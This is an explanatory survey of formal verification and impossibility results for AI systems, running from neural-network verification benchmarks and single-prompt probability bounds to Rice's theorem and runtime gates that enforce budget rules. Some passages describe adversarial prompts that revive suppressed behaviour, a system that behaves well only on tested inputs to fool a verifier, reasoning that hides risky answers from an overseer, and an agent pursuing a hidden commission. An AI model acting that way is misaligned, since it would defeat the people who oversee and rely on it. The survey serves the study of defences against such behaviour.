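Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. α,β-CROWN uses the method of lines and splits described above and runs on graphics processors. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The runner-up, which its developers built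 in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems.

The winner's 94% is a good result, but people chose these problems partly to give the tools a chance of solving them. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image problems, using networks trained to be easier to verify, and 5% were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. The networks are also small compared with language models.

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Inputs that a typical property covers |
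|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A region around several rewordings of one sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | One image with small changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with between one pixel and all pixels changed |

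The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, but their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model (one whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, anyone can download), has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. VGG16 is much bigger than either transformer, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel.

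A guarantee also depends on the verification tool being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The organisers eventually want to require each positive answer to come with a proof that an independent program could check.

### What counts as a small change to a text

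A small change is easy to define for an image but harder for text, where changing one word of an order from "approve" to "reject" reverses its meaning. The sentence classifier in the table shows one way around this. A language model rewrites a sentence in several ways, and another network turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verification tool then takes the smallest box that contains all those lists and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it.

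A company could do this for a classifier that flags deceptive messages to suppliers. The proof would cover every message whose numbers fall inside a box around those of a known deceptive message. It might not cover a new rewording, and it would not cover the much larger network that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea inside BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters. It bounds the behavior of an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in a text draws on the others, over a set of inputs built from five paraphrases of a sentence. The bounds over this set were tight enough to distinguish two heads, while bounds over every sufficiently small change to the input numbers were too loose to do so. These certificates cover only what one component attends to, so they do not yet guarantee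 anything about the model's answer.

A Lipschitz bound is another kind of guarantee, which limits a network's sensitivity across all inputs. If the bound is 10, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most ten times that distance. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes language models of 145 million parameters trained with such limits. With a bound below 10, a model correctly predicted 21% of next tokens (the fragments of text a model picks one at a time) on internet text. An ordinary model of that kind reached 39.4%, and a constrained model that matched it had a provable bound of 10²⁶⁴. The constrained model's real sensitivity is probably far lower, but a bound that large is too loose to rule out any behavior of practical interest.

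### Proofs built from an explanation

The bounds so far come from working through a network's formula mechanically. Understanding how the network does its task might let us prove more with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

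The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and the model then copies whatever gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The figures below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
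| Cubic | Analyse the model's separate paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also use the explanation of what each path does | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The proof that takes the least computation gives a much weaker guarantee because the explanation behind it isn't exact. Small leftover terms in the network look like noise and mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of these errors from one component to the next as a key challenge, and a language model has many more components. Brute force isn't feasible for a language model either, since a vocabulary of 50,000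 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

Later work extended the method to slightly richer tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how a ReLU layer adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier explanations of such networks had left this layer out. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects, and its own explanation gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. Language models may well help with this, since they can now write proofs, but a person or a model would still have to find explanations precise enough to keep the leftover terms small.

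*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies how transformers close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, or a bracket with the matching bracket. In a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, Somani extracted the small circuits that do this and verified them on all 128 inputs for each task. This was harder in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. The circuits found by search were nearly right but kept failing on some inputs that had not been used to find them. For brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact.

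Somani therefore rebuilt part of the model, replacing some attention heads with short programs and removing a normalisation step that is hard to analyse. A circuit with three connections in the rebuilt model passed verification on 1,280 prompts, and Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". The result covers only the rebuilt model's choice between a single and a double quotation mark on those prompts. It is probably the clearest evidence so far that designing a language model for verification is easier than verifying an ordinary one after training.

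### Bounds for a single prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtained sound bounds, meaning bounds that are never wrong, for models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters by considering one prompt at a time. It runs the network repeatedly and tracks the probabilities rather than analysing the network's internal numbers.

1. One run on the prompt gives the probability of every possible first token.
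2. BEAVER takes the most probable unfinished beginning and runs the network again to find the probabilities of what comes next. The probability of a longer beginning is the product of the probabilities along the way.
3. When a response is complete, a fixed checking program decides whether it satisfies the property.
4. BEAVER can stop at any time. The total probability of the responses that passed is a lower bound on the chance of satisfying the property, and 1 minus the total for those that failed is an upper bound.

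Suppose the prompt asks a buying agent for an order, and the property is that the order totals at most 60,000 dollars. If the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.90, those that failed have 0.02, and 0.08 remains unexplored, the chance of an acceptable order is between 90% and 98%.

Wadhwa and colleagues checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, using 300 adversarial prompts for each. They call a prompt risky if the chance of a violation is certain to be above 10%, and safe if it is certain to be 10% or less. For toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142, with 104 undecided. Across the five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity as a method that samples complete responses, and used less computation.

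The method is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe enough for serious use. A 10% failure rate would be far too high for payments. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 68.4% and 90.8%, which left more than a fifth of the probability unresolved even though responses were limited to 32 tokens. To establish a bound of one in a million, the method would have to resolve almost all of the probability, and the number of partial responses to explore grows quickly with length. Each prompt took about two minutes, and every new email or search result that an agent reads creates a new prompt.

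It is even harder to prove things about models that reason at length before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled pieces of reasoning from two such models and computed bounds only for the answers that followed. When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. An overseer who reads only the reasoning could miss these cases.

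### Why "never" is false under plain sampling

A company might prefer a simpler guarantee, such as one that the buyer's model never outputs a particular string *s*, like an order for 90,000 dollars. This guarantee is false for nearly all language models, however they are trained.

The last step of a language model, called softmax, turns a score *z* for each token into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

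The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability after every prompt. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Under plain sampling, which picks each token at random with exactly these probabilities, any string within the length limit can occur in reply to any prompt, a property of the distribution called full support.

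More training doesn't change this, because it moves the scores by finite amounts, but it can make a probability extremely small. At a million replies a day, a string with probability 10⁻⁹ would turn up about once every three years, while nobody would ever see one with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that a string will never appear, but it doesn't rule out a useful upper bound on the string's probability.

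Masking guarantees that a language model never outputs a forbidden token. The decoder, which is the software that picks tokens using the network's scores, sets the forbidden token's score to minus infinity before softmax, so its probability is exactly zero. This technique, called constrained decoding, can keep a tool call in the right format by masking every token that cannot continue a valid call. It can also enforce a limit of 60,000 dollars by masking any digit that would take the amount above 60,000.

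The proof that no larger request can appear is a short argument about the decoder and, like the budget proof, assumes nothing about the network. The guarantee therefore covers only the decoder's outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that it offers no protection for an open-weight model, since an adversary can run the same network without the constraint.

Masking can also change a request instead of blocking it. Suppose the network's most likely order is for 75,000 dollars. The decoder lets it write 7, 5, 0 and 0, masks the last zero, and may send a valid request for 7,500 dollars. A gate that refuses the complete request would avoid this mistake. The decoder must also check the resulting text instead of one list of tokens, because the same string can often be divided into tokens in several ways. Masking can only forbid strings, so if the decoder masks "50,000" to protect a confidential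 quote, the model can still write "fifty thousand".

Unlike plain sampling, real systems can make some strings impossible even without a mask, because computers round very small probabilities to zero. In common 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero when its score is about 104 below the highest, and in the 16-bit half-precision format a gap of about 17 is enough. But using this as a guarantee would require proving that the gap is large enough after every relevant prompt, which verification tools can't yet do for models of this size. The guarantee would also depend on the number format, which an operator may change to save money.

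Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has a single response if the arithmetic is reproducible. Running the model once on a given prompt then shows whether it outputs *s*. The same would partly hold for a model that replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give exact zeros and which Somani uses inside the attention heads.

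With any of these methods, "never says *s*" could be true for one prompt and false for another. Many models will output *s* if the prompt asks them to repeat it. A company that wants the guarantee for all prompts has to rule out every such case, and the network's probabilities determine which tokens are likely enough to be kept.

### Prompts that bring a behaviour back

Full support shows only that unwanted outputs are possible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and others, 2023) proves a stronger result in a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. Within that framework, if a model has any positive probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that weakens the behaviour without removing it therefore leaves the model open to adversarial prompts.

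The framework describes the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. It also assumes that the two remain distinguishable, so an attacker can keep adding sentences that are more likely under the bad component than under the good one. Each such sentence is evidence that the text comes from the bad component, so the model's continuation shifts toward it.

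Suppose α is one in a million and each added sentence is ten times as likely under the bad component. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of that component are

α/(1 − α) × 10ⁿ

The odds are about even after six sentences and a thousand to one after nine. If further training reduced α by another factor of a million, the attacker would need only six more sentences.

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the result depends mainly on the second assumption. A model might learn to treat a long run of suspicious sentences as a reason to refuse, and those sentences would then stop favouring the bad component. Wolf and others point to jailbreaks that make a chatbot play a malicious character. These fit the theory, but they don't show what α is for a real model or how much each sentence contributes. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. That prompt might be too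 long for the model's input or very hard to find, or a filter might block it.

The result applies to a model that responds directly to its prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a wrapper and obtain a bound that holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones. They train a second, usually much smaller, language model only on text from the permitted subject. This guide model never sees the prompt. The main model proposes a response *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, and the wrapper accepts it only if

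*L*(*y* given *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

where *L* and *G* are the probabilities under the main model and the guide, and *k* sets how strict the test is. If the wrapper rejects the response, it tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then declines to answer.

On any attempt, the chance that the main model proposes *y* and the wrapper accepts it is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The chance over all attempts is therefore at most *T* times that. The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound is the same for every prompt.

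For a 20-token response with *k* = 5 and one attempt, the bound is about 10⁻³⁰ if the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the response is on-topic and each token gets a probability of 1 in 10, the bound is far above 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict the response.

The certificate bounds the probability of one response at a time. There are so many forbidden responses that their tiny probabilities could add up to a large one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that computing the total is impractical, and instead report the worst bound over a sample of forbidden responses. The guarantee also applies only to the main model and wrapper together, so it doesn't hold if someone calls the main model directly.

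The method suits a health chatbot that must not give tax advice, because a guide trained on medical text will assign tax advice a very low probability. It would help the purchasing team less, because a guide trained on past orders would assign almost the same probability to an order for $90,000 as to one for $9,000. The company would do better to check the amount.

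## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Checking the amount on an order takes one line of code, but proving much about the network that wrote the order is usually impractical. Some researchers go further and claim that certain guarantees about AI are impossible regardless of resources. The classical theorems behind this claim are not in doubt, but the newer results depend heavily on how they define words such as "safe", "general" and "accountable".

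### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how the program is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs, where "decide" means always finish with the right answer.

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever orders anything above 60,000 dollars.
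2. Take any program *M* and any input *i*. Write a new program that runs *M* on *i*, discards whatever *M* produces, and then places an order for 90,000 dollars.
3. The new program places that order exactly if *M* eventually stops, so the checker would tell us whether *M* stops.
4. Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this for every *M* and *i*. Someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

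*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes a judge function that returns true or false for each input and output of a system. It follows that no verifier can decide, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs would pass.

The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, so it still allows proofs about a particular program, like the one the seL4 team produced. A checker can even accept every program as input and never be wrong, provided it may answer "don't know". A gate can also use simple arithmetic to check whether an order fits the remaining budget, even if nobody could have predicted what the agent would order.

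### Fixed networks and open-ended agents

A language model with limited prompt and reply lengths is a finite object, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and one could in principle run the network on each and apply the judge function. Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable but intractable, which matches the amount of computation needed to verify networks.

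An agent is different because the harness runs the model in a loop. If the agent can write files without limit and run code, it can carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem applies to the class of such agents. Strictly speaking, a real agent also has finitely many states, because a real computer has finite memory. But a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check exhaustively.

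Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every AI system be required to halt, for example by a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. The number must be fixed because, when inputs can be arbitrarily long, no general checker can verify every program, even among those that always halt. Suppose a program reads a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and places a forbidden order if *M* has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless for every *n* only if *M* never stops. With a fixed cap, an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so this obstacle no longer applies.

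The remaining problem is computing time. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases near 2^80, but at a billion checks per second that would still take about 38 million years. They also acknowledge that a guarantee of halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned and doesn't make the system aligned.

Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge function on each output as it appears and replace any output that fails with a harmless default. This gate works for any model that is sure to halt. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge function, which is again the problem of judged predicates.

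### Building only what can be verified

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI together with Max Tegmark, answers objections based on the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Melo and colleagues agree. They propose starting from a finite set of components with a proven property and combining them only through operations that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of verified systems.

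This reply to Rice's theorem is correct, but whether it helps depends on the property. Halting is easy to preserve, since a finite chain of steps that each halt also halts. Staying within a budget is harder to preserve, as the two buyers' overspend showed. Someone has to find the operations that preserve each property, and nobody has done so for "aligned". Current language models are also trained rather than assembled from proven parts, so for now the reply mainly applies to the software around them.

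Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't help either. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. So although one can check a property of any single finite machine, no procedure can decide, for every property, whether it holds for finite machines of all sizes.

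But this again rules out only a universal procedure. The budget proof holds for any number of buyers, since no step depends on how many there are. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that any given proof system leaves some true statements of this kind unprovable, but a designer can avoid depending on those.

### Deciding whether to accept a change

Suppose the company wants software, called a gate, to decide whether to install a new version of a buying agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Let an agent score 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test and 0 otherwise, and let the current agent score 0. The proof constructs a new version that runs a copy of the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts this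 version, the version scores 0 and is no better than the current agent, and if the gate rejects it, the version scores 1 and would have been an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to two other kinds of gate. A gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals fails for the same reason. So does a gate that makes random choices, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

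The gate can still be safe, as long as it is allowed to reject some good updates. A gate that installs only updates with a checkable proof of improvement will never install a bad one, though it will sometimes reject a good one. The theorem therefore limits how much progress such a gate can allow, rather than how safe it can be.

Both guarantees are possible again if the list of proposals is finite and the score counts only what an agent does within a fixed number of steps, *T*. The gate can then run every candidate for *T* steps and compare their scores. The trick from the proof no longer works, because a candidate that tried to run the gate on itself would run out of time before the gate finished. But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises with every update while the true score falls. A buying agent could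 likewise look better in each 30-day trial while getting worse over a year.

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safety property survives when a system modifies itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of programs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

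The theorem applies only if a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe. That is an odd use of "unsafe", since an agent that does nothing never breaks a budget. But a similar theorem holds without this condition.

A bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and Φ removes the answers to all inputs except one. All the conditions of the theorem hold. But Φ always destroys safety, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next version won't be. Only the status of an arbitrary, uncertified program is undecidable in this example.

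The purchasing team is a counterexample in the other direction, because its budget proof still holds even if the company replaces the language model every month and the agents' behaviour never settles. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. "General" therefore has to mean that a system may rewrite any part of itself in any way, including its own gate. People who talk about general intelligence don't usually mean that, and a company has little reason to allow it.

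The same paper proves that a system can fool any verifier that checks behaviour on finitely many inputs, by behaving well only on those inputs. This limits what testing can show, but it doesn't apply to proofs that work from the code or the design.

### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the following properties.

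- It is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof takes a system *A* that always answers when asked whether a given program halts. It then uses a program *G* that asks *A* whether *G* itself halts. If *A* answers that *G* halts, *G* runs forever. Otherwise *G* stops at once. A safe *A* can't answer that *G* halts, since that would make the answer false. So *G* does halt, and anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can prove this in a few lines. *A* can never give this answer, so by definition it isn't an AGI.

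The proof is correct, but its definition of AGI excludes people too. Imagine a program that asks Anna, a mathematician who never makes false claims, whether it will halt. It runs forever if she says yes and halts if she gives any other answer. Anna can't say yes, because that would be false, but her colleagues, who trust her, can see that the program will halt. By this definition, she lacks general intelligence because of one question written specially for her. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are better reasoners than machines in general, and they acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

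"Safe" also has a different meaning here than in ordinary usage. A buyer is unsafe if it misquotes one price, but not if it pays a fraudulent supplier without asserting anything. Under this definition, the purchasing gate can be both safe and trusted, in which case the theorem implies only that it isn't an AGI.

The result still holds under slightly looser definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a time-limited version in which a short proof shows that a program will not halt within *T* steps, but a safe system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. In another version, the system gives probabilities that need only be accurate to within 0.25. If it always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but about which the system never gives an answer. Retraining the system to handle such a program creates a new system, for which someone can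 write another.

### The Löbian obstacle

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. One such reasoner acts only when it can prove, in some formal system Σ, that the action meets its goal. To build a successor that also acts only on proofs in Σ, the reasoner needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true, because it can't foresee every situation the successor will face.

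The notation □*X* means "Σ proves *X*". The first agent has to prove □*X* → *X* for every statement *X*. The obstacle is Löb's theorem: if Σ proves □*X* → *X*, then Σ proves *X*. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability.

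1. Assume that Σ proves □*X* → *X*. Let *S* be a sentence for which Σ proves that *S* is equivalent to □*S* → *X*.
2. If Σ proves *S*, it also proves □*S* → *X*. It can also verify its own proof of *S*, so it proves □*S*, and therefore *X*. Σ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*X*.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □*S* → *X*. But that is equivalent to *S*, so Σ proves *S*.
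4. Since Σ now proves *S*, it proves □*S* as well, and from □*S* → *X* it proves *X*.

If Σ proved □*X* → *X* for every *X*, it would therefore prove every *X*, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can't prove this general claim about its successor's proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it can't prove the claim about its own present reasoning either.

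An agent can endorse a successor that uses a weaker system. If we add to Σ the assumption that everything Σ proves is true, the resulting stronger system can trust Σ, but each generation is then weaker than the one before it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 and gave two constructions that avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each construction produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of strength chosen at the start.

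Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences, and proposes two that don't. Logical induction, cited in *Embedded Agency* (2019), assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved. These results about idealised reasoners are useful, but none allows a consistent system like Σ to prove its own soundness.

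It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which don't act on proofs in a fixed system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that successful AI had moved from logic to statistical learning. It added that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The obstacle also concerns trust in everything a successor might prove, whereas the purchasing company needs only a proof that a new gate's code preserves the budget rule. That is an ordinary theorem about the code, and it holds however the agents behind the gate reason. The company must still trust the logic in which it states the theorem, as seL4's maintainers do when they list the axioms among their assumptions.

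### Whether anyone is accountable

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) want to divide responsibility for each type of outcome among the people and AI agents involved, subject to four axioms.

- Only those who causally affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they knew and did.
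- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They prove that this is impossible if people and sufficiently autonomous agents influence each other in a loop. For each agent, they multiply a measure of how often it acts outside human approval by a measure of how independent its beliefs are. Λ is the smallest such product in the loop. According to one of their lemmas, there are outcomes that no member of a loop of *n* can predict with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*.

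Suppose a research agent proposes products to a buying agent, which sends orders to a manager for approval, and only the research agent sees the manager's decisions and adapts to them. The loop has three members, so the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% with no one. If the research agent doesn't see the manager's decisions, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

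The second axiom is the main problem. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of causing a crash and causes one, with nobody else involved. The axiom limits the driver's responsibility to 1%, so the other 99% is assigned to no one. The axioms therefore fail even for an ordinary accident without AI. This contradicts the paper's claim that a valid division always exists below the threshold, which assumes that the limits on the shares add up to at least 1. In law and common sense, the driver's responsibility depends on whether they should have foreseen the risk, rather than on how likely the crash was.

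The lemma also looks doubtful. Its proof sketch derives a limit on how well someone can predict an outcome from a limit on how much information they have about it. But anyone can predict an outcome that happens 99% of the time, even with no information about the particular case.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this test checks only the model's internal consistency, not how well it describes real systems. They also mention that holding groups responsible would avoid the impossibility. Courts already do this when they make several defendants each liable for the whole harm. A company can also name a budget owner who answers for any overspend, however unpredictable. This arrangement would break the second axiom, but most people would still call it accountability.

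### Agreement when a process may crash

A theorem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published in 1985 applies more directly to teams of agents. It concerns several processes that must agree on one value by sending messages. Every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long, and one process may crash without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that the surviving processes eventually decide and that they never decide on different values.

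The reason is that a crashed process looks exactly like a slow one. Suppose two buyers and a reviewer must choose a supplier together, and the reviewer has gone silent. The buyers may wait forever if the reviewer has crashed, but if they go ahead, a slow reviewer may have already settled on a different supplier. The proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can always keep the decision open, because any message about to settle it can be delayed until it no longer would.

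The argument doesn't depend on how the processes work internally, so more intelligent processes face the same limit. *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post by a verification researcher, applies the argument to coding agents. An agent reads its messages only when it finishes a chain of reasoning or a tool call, which could take any amount of time. It can also effectively crash by running a command that never ends. The post describes agents that keep reversing each other's design decisions. This fits the theorem only loosely, because it can happen even when every message arrives promptly and nothing crashes.

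Distributed systems have worked under this limit for decades, because engineers weaken one of the assumptions.

- Protocols can rely on partial synchrony, which means that delays eventually stay within some limit. Processes then use timeouts, and they reach agreement once the network behaves well enough.
- A failure detector reports which processes seem to have crashed. It can make some mistakes and still be good enough for consensus. The blog post suggests giving agents a tool that lists running processes, but notes that an agent can be running and still be stuck.
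- Randomised protocols can reach agreement with probability 1, although no fixed deadline is certain.

In such protocols, the processes never reach different decisions, and only the time they take to decide is uncertain. The theorem prevents the company from guaranteeing a liveness property unconditionally, but it doesn't affect any safety property. The budget limit holds even if the team gets stuck, but guaranteeing that every order eventually gets an answer requires an assumption about timing or chance.

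The purchasing team can avoid most of this by letting one gate with one database decide the order of requests, so the agents don't have to agree among themselves. If the machine running the gate fails, all purchases stop until someone repairs it. Running copies of the gate on several machines removes this weakness, but the copies then have to reach consensus.

Timeouts also need care, because silence does not always mean failure. The gate released a reservation after an hour without a reply from the bank, but the money left the account anyway. It is safer to respond to a timeout with an action that does no harm if the order has not failed, such as asking the bank about the original order while keeping the money reserved.

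## Enforcing an invariant outside the model

A purchasing team with one gate and one database has a simple guarantee because every request reaches the gate in a definite order. The budget proof is a special case of a short theorem that also covers many other rules, and several research groups have built systems around it.

### The gate theorem

Let *Inv* be a predicate on the state of a system. Agents send requests, and the gate either admits a request, which changes the state, or refuses it, which leaves the state unchanged. The theorem requires two conditions.

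- *Inv* is true in the first state.
- If *Inv* is true and the gate admits a request, *Inv* is also true in the resulting state.

*Inv* is therefore true in every state the system reaches, whatever the agents request. The proof is the same induction as for the budget. *Inv* is true at the start, a refused request leaves the state unchanged, and an admitted request keeps *Inv* true by the second condition.

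The simplest way to meet the condition on admission is to compute the resulting state and test *Inv* on it. This works for any rule that software can evaluate, but it may leave the agents stuck. Suppose the gate tested only whether the amount spent stays within 100,000 dollars. The two buyers could then reserve 60,000 dollars each, and the gate would have to refuse the later payment, perhaps after the supplier had shipped the goods. The rule would hold, but a reservation would no longer mean that a buyer can pay. The gate can avoid this by testing the stronger predicate, which also counts reservations.

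A real gate satisfies the theorem only if four assumptions hold.

- Every action that can affect the rule passes through the gate.
- The agents cannot change the gate, its rules or its records.
- The gate's information about the state is accurate when it decides.
- The gate's code does what the theorem requires.

Enforcement is complete only if every action passes through the gate, an assumption that people can easily overlook when they concentrate on the rules. If three tools can move money, all three must go through the gate, even if the rule itself has been proved. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools and does not follow from the rules. They added an automatic test that takes every tool able to store a protected record, tries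 to store one somewhere forbidden, and checks that the attempt is refused. A company can run a test like this whenever it adds a tool.

The theorem also assumes that only admitted requests change the state. In practice a bank charges fees, and a cloud computing bill grows while jobs run. The gate can't refuse these changes, so the rule has to leave room for them.

### Making the agent supply a proof

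*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) has the agent prove that each of its tool calls is acceptable. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997 so that a computer could run a stranger's program after checking a proof that came with it. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. It attaches a formal proof to every tool call, and the Airlock runs the call only if a small checker accepts the proof. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try again.

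In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so the agent tries to book it. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so the statement that the booking respects the contract is false and has no proof, and the Airlock refuses the booking without having to detect the agent's motive. A language model produces the rating using a prompt that both parties fixed in advance, so the rating is still a judged predicate.

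The Airlock works out what the agent must prove. Let *C* be the contract's clauses taken together. Each tool comes with a model *D* that lists the states that may arise during a call, including states halfway through it and changes caused by outsiders. The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. For every state that satisfies *C* and is consistent with this view, the agent must prove that

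- *D* admits at least one state for this call, and
- *C* is true in every state that *D* admits.

*D* must admit at least one state. If it admitted none, the condition that *C* is true in every state *D* admits would hold automatically, and the agent could make a call about which nobody had promised anything.

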